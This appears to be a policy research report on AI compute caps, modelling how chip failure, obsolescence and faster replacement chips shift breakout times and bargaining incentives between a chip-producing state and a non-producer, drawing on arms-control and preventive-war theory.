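# How aging AI chips change breakout times under a compute cap

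## Chip caps, breakout time and the ways a chip ages

A compute cap is an agreement that limits how much computing power its parties may use for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of that power comes from accelerators, chips built for the calculations that train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Accelerators are expensive and specialized, and frontier AI development needs thousands of them, so inspectors would have something physical to count. No such cap is in force. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

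Suppose two states each freeze their stock at 100,000 accelerators of the same model, so they start with equal computing power. Five years later, some chips on both sides have failed, faster ones exist, and perhaps only one state has factories that can make them. If the agreement lets that state replace failed chips with new ones, its stock will have more computing power than its rival's. An inspector who counted only chips would find the rival slightly short but miss most of the difference in computing power.

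### Stocks and flows

A cap can limit a party's stock, which is the number of chips it holds, or its flow, which is the number it makes or buys in a year. A "frozen stock" is the set of chips a party holds when the cap takes effect and may not enlarge. Freezing the stock leaves open whether a party may replace a chip that breaks and, if so, whether the replacement must be the same speed. A limit on production alone does not restrict chips that already exist.

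Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat existing and new chips as separate enforcement problems. They think monitors can follow new chips from the factory into supervised data centers, because so few firms make the advanced parts. Finding existing chips is harder, especially in smaller facilities. The paper cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large data centers it identified house only 15% of the total.

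The MIRI draft has rules for both the stock and the flow of chips. Within 120 days each party must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. Without that rule a party could report chips as broken and keep running them. Inspectors monitor chip factories, and the treaty's executive council may limit yearly production to a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The draft's main prohibition restricts the use of chips by banning training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It does not freeze any party's stock outright.

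"Aging chips" could mean chips that have failed, or chips that still work but lag behind the latest model. If the replacement rule lets a party replace a working H100 with a faster chip, the party can increase its total computing power without increasing its number of chips.

### Breakout time

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. It commonly refers to the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, usually taken as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Before an interim deal in 2013, estimates for Iran were two to three months. The fuller agreement of 2015 increased that to about twelve months by limiting Iran to the equivalent of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas and 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type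 for enrichment.

Breakout estimates depend on the type and efficiency of the centrifuges, the uranium already on hand and how many machines the analyst expects to break. Most of these inputs have a counterpart in a data center, and so do the measure's weaknesses. Breakout time doesn't show whether a state intends to build a weapon, and it may end well before the state has a usable one. The Arms Control Association mentions a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build the bomb.

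For AI, breakout time here means the time from a party's decision to violate the agreement until it reaches a stated forbidden capability. The capability has to be stated, because "dangerous AI" has no equivalent of 25 kilograms. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they fall back on the amount of computation as a proxy. With that proxy, breakout time comes down to simple arithmetic:

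$$\text{breakout time} = \text{preparation time} + \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

*C* is the number of operations the forbidden training run needs, *N* the number of chips, *p* the operations per second each chip can perform, and *u* the share of that performance the run uses.

If 100,000 H100s run at 40% of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, together they do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft, would then take 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days. These are round numbers for illustration, not an estimate of what any forbidden capability would need.

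The length of the run depends heavily on the assumptions. In their example, Scher and colleagues assume 50% use and an 8-bit number format, settings they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 works about twice as fast in that format as in the 16-bit format used for the 145-day figure. With those settings, 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years for 10<sup>24</sup>, and the 100,000 chips above would finish their run in about 58 days instead of 145. A party that could pool a million H100s would need only about two weeks even at 40% use in the 16-bit format, and most of its breakout time would then be preparation.

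Preparation time depends on what the party already has. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which also draws on Epoch AI's data, estimates that the fastest buildout of a frontier data center so far took around four months and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build will take twelve. If the party with 100,000 H100s had to spend four months building first, its breakout time would be about 265 days, and doubling the number of chips would cut that only to about 192. If the chips are already in a working data center, the party may only need to expel the inspectors and load the code. If the parties dismantled both the chips and the supply chain behind them, Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. To preserve safe uses of existing AI, Scher and colleagues chose to rely on verification and enforcement instead.

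### Detection and response

Breakout time matters because the other party has to act before it runs out. Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until the other party knows of it. In nuclear safeguards, the same term means an upper limit. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines it as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion of nuclear material and its detection by inspectors.

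Detecting a violation is not enough, because responding also takes time. The response window is the time within which the other party must detect a violation and act for its response to matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, calculates this window for a case in which a lagging country secretly advances while the leader stays paused. The window equals the time the laggard needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. If catching up takes twelve months and restarting takes two, the leader must detect the violation within ten months. Similarly, detection time plus the delay in responding must be less than the breakout time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, sets a similar condition for a world in which rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage.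 Each side must be able to see and disrupt the other's project faster than that project could win a decisive advantage.

An open violation would be detected almost immediately. A secret one could use either known data centers or hidden ones, so inspectors must check that known data centers are doing what their owners declare and establish that no hidden ones exist (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 40% use, 10,000 H100s would need about four years for the run that 100,000 finish in 145 days. Staying below 10 megawatts would therefore make breakout much longer, unless the violator can link several hidden sites or has a forbidden goal that needs far less computation.

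### Three losses under one name

People often say that AI chips depreciate within a few years. For breakout time the word runs together losses that have quite different effects.

Attrition, the yearly share of chips that physically fail beyond repair, lowers *N*. If a party loses a fifth of its 100,000 H100s and cannot replace them, the 145-day run takes 181 days.

Obsolescence is the loss of a working chip's value because newer chips do more for the same money or power. It lowers the price a buyer would pay, perhaps steeply, but doesn't change *p*, so the run still takes 145 days.

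When a rival gets better chips, a party's existing chips stay the same in number and speed, but its stock becomes less powerful relative to the rival's. Relative breakout time, which is one party's breakout time divided by the other's, measures this effect. It can change a lot even when the first party's own breakout time stays the same.

All of this assumes that a working H100 does as many operations per second in its fifth year as in its first. This is a simplification. The chip's design fixes its circuits and rated speed, but an operator might run worn chips more slowly to make them last longer, which would lower *p*. Still, the assumption is much closer to the truth than the idea that a chip loses some of its speed every year, as the word "depreciation" suggests. The formula counts a working chip in full even if it has lost most of its resale value.

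Scher and colleagues worry less about sales of chips than about sales of the equipment that makes them, partly because "the lifecycle of AI chips is typically only a few years". If that lifecycle reflects physical failure, a frozen stock would be gone within those few years. But a company may also retire a working chip because a newer one does the same job with less electricity. Under a freeze the owner can't buy a newer chip, so the old one probably stays in service longer. A state in the middle of a breakout would care even less about its electricity bill. Obsolescence could still matter where power is scarce, since inefficient chips use more of a fixed supply and some might have to stay switched off.

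### Adding up unlike chips

Once a stock contains chips of more than one vintage (the year or generation of a chip's design), a plain count is a poor guide to breakout. The usual remedy is to count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and also express it in the units used in US export controls. They chose operations per second because they consider it more relevant than other measures of a chip, such as memory. For example, 50,000 H100s and 25,000 chips that are twice as fast make 100,000 H100-equivalents. The total combines *N* and *p* in a single number.

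A frozen stock measured this way shrinks only as chips fail. If a party replaces each failed H100 with a chip four times as fast, its chip count stays the same but its H100-equivalents rise. Once it has replaced a tenth of the stock, it has 30% more computing power than it started with. A cap on the number of chips would allow this increase, which a cap on H100-equivalents would prohibit.

There are three main views about what this implies. The first is that a cap favors the party that can make new chips, because only that party can refill its stock, and the new chips will be better than the old ones. The second is that who is ahead matters less, because growing compute and better algorithms shorten every party's breakout time until no party could detect a violation and respond before it succeeded. The third is that the parties should control new production along with the existing stock,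 so that the cap also covers replacement chips.

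## The view that a cap favors the party that can make new chips

Before signing a compute cap, a state without advanced chip factories can see that a rival with them will pull ahead if the agreement allows faster replacements. It therefore has a reason to stay out of the agreement or break it early.

The argument comes from research on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

### Promises a stronger state has no reason to keep

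Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. States may miss it because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. Even when both can see the settlement, they may face a commitment problem, in which one state will have a reason to break the agreement later and nobody can force it to comply.

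In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide something of value over and over again. The rising state makes a demand in each period, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> now and a higher *p*<sub>2</sub> from the next period on. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state will put up with. It would gladly promise moderation today if that prevented a war, but the promise is worth nothing once its strength has grown. The best it can do is to give up everything in the current period, which may not make up for all the later ones. The declining state then attacks at once if

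$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where *c*<sub>B</sub> is its cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states put on the next period compared with this one.

This can happen even when neither state is aggressive and both know how strong they are and what the other wants. The declining state fights because, as Fearon puts it, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, though it may not expect an attack.

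Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914. German leaders saw Russian military power growing and worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where their ally Austria-Hungary had much to lose. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody would have expected it to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but didn't cause the war by itself.

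A similar problem arises when states bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad, largely because Finnish leaders expected him to use the islands to press for more. AI chips are similar because a rule about who may install new ones also determines who will be stronger when the parties next disagree.

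*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI far more capable than humans. Its author thinks it more than 50% likely that a country that develops such AI alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. With that advantage, it could break earlier treaties and nobody could punish it. Other countries might accept its success if it could guarantee to share the benefits, but it has no way to do so.

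### How large and fast the shift has to be

States grow at different rates all the time without going to war over it, so the argument needs a threshold. Fearon treats the cost of war as a one-time sum, which becomes negligible next to an endless stream of future benefits if the states are patient enough. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets war destroy a fixed fraction *d* of everything at stake instead. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ from one period to the next, and the states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

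$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

Suppose each state would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, and war would destroy 20% of the stake. By fighting now, the declining state can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the stake. If it waits until its rival's chance has risen to 80%, the rival can expect 64% from a war and will accept no less in a settlement. That would leave the declining state 36%, so it fights now. If the rival's chance rose only to 70%, waiting would leave the declining state 44%, and it would keep the peace. In this example, the declining state fights if the shift is larger than 25 percentage points.

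More generally, Powell finds that bargaining fails when the shift within one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting, so a more destructive conflict requires a larger shift. From even odds, a side's chance of winning can't rise by more than 50 percentage points, so the shift can never be large enough if the conflict would destroy a third or more of the stake, as a nuclear war presumably would. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a nuclear state to start an all-out war over chip replacements.

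But a state that expects to fall behind has options short of war. It can refuse to sign the cap, begin its own breakout while chip stocks are still equal, or sabotage its rival's data centers. Each would harm the state less than a war, so a smaller shift in power would justify it. In *Part III* of a report series on security devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect this kind of pressure on states that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI. Such states might use their military advantage before it loses its value, or bargain early for a guarantee that the balance of power will hold.

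Powell describes a second route to conflict, in which a state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. Under a cap, the weaker party would have to pay for monitoring and keep a response ready, and if its rival's breakout time kept falling, it would have less and less time to detect a breakout and respond.

### Two parties under a limit on chip numbers

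An example calculated for this report with round numbers shows how quickly equal stocks of chips could diverge.

Two parties, a producer and a non-producer of chips, each hold 100,000 identical chips and need 12 months to break out. The cap limits only the number of chips. The producer replaces its 20,000 oldest chips each year with the current model, and the performance of new models doubles every two years. The non-producer replaces nothing and loses 5% of its chips a year to physical failure. Both have working data centers, so the whole 12 months is computing time.

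| Years after the cap | Producer's stock, in original chips | Producer's breakout time | Non-producer's stock, in original chips | Non-producer's breakout time | Relative breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 12.0 months | 100,000 | 12.0 months | 1.0 |
| 1 | 108,300 | 11.1 months | 95,000 | 12.6 months | 1.1 |
| 2 | 128,300 | 9.4 months | 90,300 | 13.3 months | 1.4 |
| 3 | 164,900 | 7.3 months | 85,700 | 14.0 months | 1.9 |
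| 4 | 224,900 | 5.3 months | 81,500 | 14.7 months | 2.8 |
| 5 | 318,000 | 3.8 months | 77,400 | 15.5 months | 4.1 |

A chip from the fifth year is 5.7 times as fast as an original. By then the producer has replaced its whole stock. It still owns 100,000 chips, but they do the work of about 318,000 originals.

The gap exists mainly because the producer's replacement chips are faster. If the non-producer lost only 1% of its chips a year, its breakout time after five years would still be 12.6 months, more than three times the producer's 3.8. If it lost 5% a year but the producer could replace old chips only with new copies of the original model, the times would be 15.5 and 12 months, so failures alone would make the non-producer take 1.3 times as long.

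Some of the assumptions exaggerate the gap. The producer's newer chips never fail, for instance, and neither party needs preparation time. If four of the original 12 months were preparation that faster chips couldn't shorten, the breakout times after five years would be 6.5 and 14.3 months, a ratio of 2.2. The example also assumes the producer can retire about 15,000 working chips a year, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves open whether a party may do that.

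Applying Powell's condition requires translating computing power into a chance of prevailing in a dispute, and there is no established way to do that. If, as a rough stand-in, each party's chance equals its share of the two stocks combined, the producer's chance would rise from 50% to 80% in five years. That 30-point shift would be enough for the non-producer to act now if the conflict would destroy 20% of the stake. But the shift is at most eight points in any single year, which would justify only a conflict that destroys less than about 7% of the stake. The non-producer's choice therefore depends heavily on whether the parties can adjust their bargain along the way.

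A gradual change in breakout times may also have a sudden effect. Suppose that the non-producer needs six months to detect a breakout and respond. For the first three years, the producer's breakout takes longer than that, so the non-producer can stop it. In the fourth year, the producer's breakout time falls to 5.3 months, and from then on the non-producer has to rely on its rival's goodwill. The producer doesn't face the same problem, because the non-producer would need more than a year to break out.

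Powell examines such jumps in a later model of Fearon's, in which states bargain over territory that also confers military strength. The states never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, but they may fight if a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds sharply. Powell calculates that a jump guarantees war only if it is at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the stake, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Losing the ability to stop a rival's breakout could well be a jump of that size if the forbidden capability is as powerful as supporters of a cap fear.

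The same drift weakens a hopeful result from Aarne and Petrie, who model an AI agreement between two blocs, either of which could defect and restart the race. They find that both would probably stay in if winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, and the perceived risk of catastrophe in a race is at least 10%. The 75% ceiling may be reasonable when the blocs have equal stocks, but it is less reasonable for a producer with four times its rival's computing power. The non-producer's best time to defect is the first day of the cap, when the stocks are still equal.

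### A contest between industrial bases

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject capping altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published that July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute. They argue that American and Chinese policy both make a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability and argue that states compete over the industrial base behind it: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy.

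The two-party example fits this criticism well, although the link to aging chips is an inference from their argument. A first-day chip count covers what each side's industry has delivered so far but leaves out what its factories will deliver under the replacement rule. After five years, those later deliveries account for nearly all the difference.

The authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that its ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of them. They edited the text. The argument may still be right, but readers should check its reasoning rather than treat it as the finding of a study.

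Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion seems to contradict the view in this section. They think an agreement would hurt the United States, which has the stronger chip industry, and help China. China trails in advanced models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down, and they expect it to cheat while American law would force American companies to comply.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare the cap with. The cap in the example clearly favors the producer compared with the equal stocks of the first day, but it may not compared with having no cap. Without a limit, the producer could keep its old chips and still add 20,000 new ones a year. Even after losing 5% of the old chips a year, it would have the equivalent of about 395,000 originals after five years instead of 318,000, and it would probably buy far more than 20,000 a year. A non-producer that expects to lose an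 open race by a wide margin might sign a cap that slows how fast it falls behind, though it would still prefer a stricter replacement rule.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for what matters in AI, including hours of chip use, trained models and engineers. That is plausible for engineers but harder to accept for chips, because they recommend strict export controls on hardware, including chips already in circulation, and a government can't enforce such controls without knowing roughly where the chips are. They admit that enforcement is imperfect. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

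These leaks and the limited life of the industrial advantage are both reasons to doubt the example's assumption that the non-producer gets nothing new for five years. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's chokepoints, such as its control of chipmaking tools, have a half-life of five to ten years. They think strict controls could achieve the longer figure. If the non-producer can build its own factories within the life of the agreement, it has less to fear from waiting. How close any real state is to doing so depends on its actual production, which differs widely between countries.

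### Short terms and notice periods

The simplest reply is to end or revise the agreement before the gap grows large. In the example, the producer's relative advantage is only 1.4 after two years, compared with 4.1 after five.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year agreement that could be extended by two years. The term is meant to give a new organization time to work out when AI development can safely continue. It is unrelated to aging chips, and five years would be long for unequal parties. If the parties in the example used the extension, the producer's breakout time would fall to 1.9 months by the seventh year, and the non-producer's would rise to 17.2 months, about nine times as long.

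Arms control treaties have often had fixed terms. START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a term of 15 years. Its successor, New START, had a term of ten years that could be extended once by up to five. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, had to run for about 14 years before a party could end it, and ending it required two years' notice. Japan eventually gave notice, after several parties had broken the treaty's spirit or terms.

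A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and familiar to diplomats. Its drawbacks, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, are that AI developers who expect no renewal can use the remaining time to prepare, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome knows when to lobby. A chip producer could prepare better than its rival by building empty data centers and scheduling chip deliveries for the day after expiry.

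Expiry also brings back Fearon's problem when the parties negotiate renewal. By the fifth year the producer could easily win an open race, so it can ask for better terms in return for extending the cap, and the non-producer knows this when it signs the original agreement.

Reviews every year or two would keep the shift in power between reviews small, but Krainin (2015) shows that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. A patient producer has little reason to accept less in the first year than it could secure by waiting until the fifth. A review therefore has to be able to change the trend, for instance by tightening the replacement rule or giving the non-producer new chips. If it only renegotiates how other benefits are divided, the two parties' chip stocks will keep drifting apart.

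A party that had accepted a bad replacement rule couldn't count on general treaty law to release it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, which would be hard to claim about a gap that anyone could have calculated in advance.

A party could also leave the agreement through a withdrawal clause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with six months under START and three under New START. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. The four months are based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data center. Even the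 fastest build would take about four months, so members that leave after four months could still stay ahead.

Notice helps much less between two unequal members, because it protects a party only against surprise, and the non-producer's main problem is that it is slower even when it isn't surprised. Suppose that the producer in the example announces its withdrawal after five years and complies for another four months. The non-producer gains some time to prepare, but if both then start computing on the same day, the producer finishes in under four months and the non-producer nearly a year later.

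### Compensation and guaranteed supply

Fearon points to a remedy, which is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength or limit it. The state may have good reason to do this if it prevents an attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one great power gained territory, the others sometimes received some too, so that none had a reason to strike first.

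Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, extends this idea with a model in which shifts in power never lead to war if both states have complete information and can negotiate over the things that determine their power. States have limited themselves in this way by creating demilitarized zones and abandoning weapons programs. This is a strong reply in the case of chips, because the drafters of a cap would have to decide how fast a party may upgrade its chips anyway, whereas no treaty could have stopped the Russian economy from growing before 1914.

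In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs that supports a similar conclusion. They argue that economic growth alone rarely causes a large and rapid shift in power. Most such shifts come from a state's decision to invest in its military. If rivals can see that decision clearly, peace prevails because the state knows that investing would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the growth of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, which the United States never considered a security threat, with a decision by Iran to build nuclear weapons, which would immediately transform its position.

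Upgrading a chip stock falls between the two. It takes years, like economic growth, but a government can decide to stop it. Inspectors could reveal the upgrades, but a limit on chip numbers would permit them. Transparency helps only if the other party could object and credibly threaten to respond.

If compensation in chips came late, it would have to be large. To match the producer after five years without exceeding 100,000 chips, the non-producer would need about 47,000 of the newest model, more than the producer itself installs as replacements in two years. If the producer instead guaranteed to sell its rival 20,000 chips a year, of the same models it installed itself, the two stocks would stay equal throughout.

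The guarantee is a promise by the stronger party. If the producer kept that promise for five years and then stopped deliveries, the producer would have about 1.5 times its rival's computing power one year later. The gap would grow faster than in the first year of the original example, because by then each annual batch of chips would be far better than the chips it replaces. The non-producer would have some warning, and it could ask for a reserve of spare chips in a neutral country to cover a year or two without deliveries.

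As a more basic safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest that states deliberately spread the supply chain so that no single state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. They note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for these chips even now. A producer that cut off its rival might then lose a supplier it needed for its own replacement chips. They also think that security devices on the chips could make it safer to share technology, which might ease commitment problems. But a state with independent production could still make chips without these devices, so they expect the parties to keep renegotiating which chips the rules cover.

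Equal supply also has a drawback for both parties, because after five years of matching deliveries each would hold the equivalent of 318,000 original chips and could break out in 3.8 months.

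## The view that growing compute and better algorithms shorten every party's breakout time

Matching deliveries would keep the parties' relative breakout time at 1, but equal exposure would be little help to a party that needs six months to detect a violation and respond. On this second view, the time each party has to stop the other matters more than the balance between them.

### A pause in which chips keep accumulating

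Gan uses a model to test Plan A, a proposed five-year pause between the United States and China. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. Both countries stop research that would make their AI more capable, so the gap between their best AI systems stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes its research while the leader stays paused, its progress each month is the sum of its own research and what it picks up from the leader's more advanced work, which Gan calls diffusion. Its own research speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models to help. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research.

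If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year to cheat, the gap is the same size, but the follower has four times the computing power. Its research runs twice as fast, and it catches up in 8.61 months. After two years, it has sixteen times the computing power and needs 5.74 months.

An inspector who compared the two countries' best models would see no change over those two years. Gan points out that this case differs from the shifts in power that Powell studied, because the visible gap stays fixed while the ability to break out grows unseen.

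The accumulated chips also matter when a pause ends lawfully. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), describes how a lab that pauses resumes with more computing power than it had when it stopped and passes later milestones faster. It also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, that this could make AI progress extremely fast once an agreement expires.

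### How much monitoring the countries would pay for

A shorter response window requires more monitoring, which the countries may decide costs too much. In Gan's model, each country receives a payoff *P* from a mutual pause, a higher payoff *B* from a breakout that its rival fails to answer, and a lower payoff *R* from an open race. Inspectors detect a violation at an average rate of *m* per month. If they find it within the response window of *w* months, the rival restarts and the violator gets only *R*.

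The chance of escaping detection for the whole window is *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so a country complies if *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>(*B* − *R*) is no more than *P* − *R*. Monitoring at rate *m* also costs each country *k* × *m*, and neither will join unless the pause is still worth at least as much as a race after it has paid. Cooperation therefore requires a monitoring rate that satisfies both conditions:

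$$\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{B-R}{P-R} \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{P-R}{k}$$

Gan sets *P* at 2.5, *B* at 3.2, *R* at 1 and *k* at 27 for both countries. The most either would pay for is then about 0.056 findings a month. The least that would deter the follower rises as its catch-up time falls:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed, in findings per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 |
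| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time reaches that length at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

These monitoring standards are modest. At the first-day rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation and have a 32% chance of finding it in time. That chance is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government might want that success rate below 10%. By Gan's formula, achieving this would require about 0.19 findings a month even on the first day, more than three times what either country would pay for.

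### Rivals with similar computing power

The follower in the main example is weak. Its own research uses the equivalent of only 1.7% of the leader's computing power, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan also considers followers that are still six months behind but rely more on their own research. If 41% of the initial progress comes from diffusion, the first-day catch-up time is 7.6 months and cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. A follower with no diffusion but as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would accept, so the pause could never start.

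Between countries of equal capability, the response window disappears altogether if merely being ahead is decisive, because a violator pulls ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how long a violator would need to build a lead large enough to decide the contest. If that takes Δ months on the first day of the pause, then *d* months later it takes

$$\tau(d) = h\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{2^{\Delta/h} - 1}{2^{d/h}}\right)$$

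where *h* is the number of months in which research capacity doubles, 12 in the model. A lead that takes 12 months to build at the start takes 7.02 months after a year and 3.86 after two. The figure after a year is a little more than half because a shorter program gains less from the chips that arrive while it runs.

If a decisive lead takes 12 months to build (Δ = 12 months), cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If it takes 18 months, cooperation is possible until month 22.8, and if it takes only six, cooperation can't begin.

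### What the dates depend on

All these dates depend heavily on the inputs. In the main example, either a two-month delay in restarting or computing power that doubles every three months instead of six brings the last date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much the pause can't start. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5, because it makes the pause more valuable to both.

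The assumed growth in computing power may be too fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Sales are different from the installed stock, but if sales kept growing at that rate, the stock would eventually grow as fast. If computing power doubled every nine months, research capacity would double every 18 months, and the last date for equal rivals with a 12-month decisive lead would move from month 12.4 to about month 17.

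The national payoffs are harder to check. Gan says no evidence guides them, and the paper is a single-author preprint whose calibration is only illustrative. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The payoffs are also based on milder dangers than those in the scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart, even after finding a violation. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

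Another assumption is that a temporary lead decides the contest. If the follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never reacted, the follower would overtake the leader's frozen level. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. At the same capability and date, the follower's research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. The response window therefore matters only if the follower could use its lead before the leader regained it.

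The model gives little reason to trust a particular month, but Gan's general result depends on fewer of these assumptions. If capabilities stay frozen while a potential violator's research capacity keeps growing, the violator will need less time to catch up the later it starts.

### If only one side can replace its chips

The pause Gan models freezes capabilities but lets chips accumulate, whereas a compute cap would restrict the chips. Gan doesn't model such a cap, so what follows is an inference from the model's equations and published values.

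If the follower can't make or buy new chips, its research capacity stops growing, so a secret program that starts in the second year has no advantage over one that starts on the first day. With Gan's other values, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up whenever it began. If it lost 5% of its chips a year, that time would rise only from about 15.3 months to 15.7 over the first two years.

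The stock matters so little because this follower makes most of its progress through diffusion. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its first-day catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. Keeping algorithms secret would therefore give the leader more time at the start than restricting the follower's chips. But slower chip growth becomes more valuable as the pause continues. At month 24, the follower with half the growth would still need more than nine months to catch up, compared with 5.74 in the main example.

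The leader's breakout time can shrink even when the follower's doesn't. In the two-party example, if the breakout consisted of research with Gan's diminishing returns, the producer's faster chips would cut its breakout time after five years to 6.7 months instead of 3.8. The non-producer's time would lengthen to 13.6 months, and the relative breakout time would be 2.0 instead of 4.1.

The producer's breakout time would not fall below Gan's critical window until the fifth year. A replacement rule that allows faster chips therefore shortens breakout times much more slowly than unrestricted growth does, at least until its effect accumulates. The non-producer also becomes the more exposed party, the reverse of Gan's main example.

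The non-producer could also become more willing to cheat as it grows weaker. In Gan's main example, each country would get half the control over the outcome of an open race. If the leader would get 60% instead, the last date for cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9, because the follower gains less from the pause and more from a successful breakout. Gan doesn't link these shares to computing power, but a widening chip gap would presumably shift them in the producer's favor.

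### How fast algorithms improve

A cap on chips doesn't directly limit gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let a developer reach a given capability with less computing power. In the breakout formula, these gains reduce *C*, the number of operations the forbidden run needs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect to owning more hardware.

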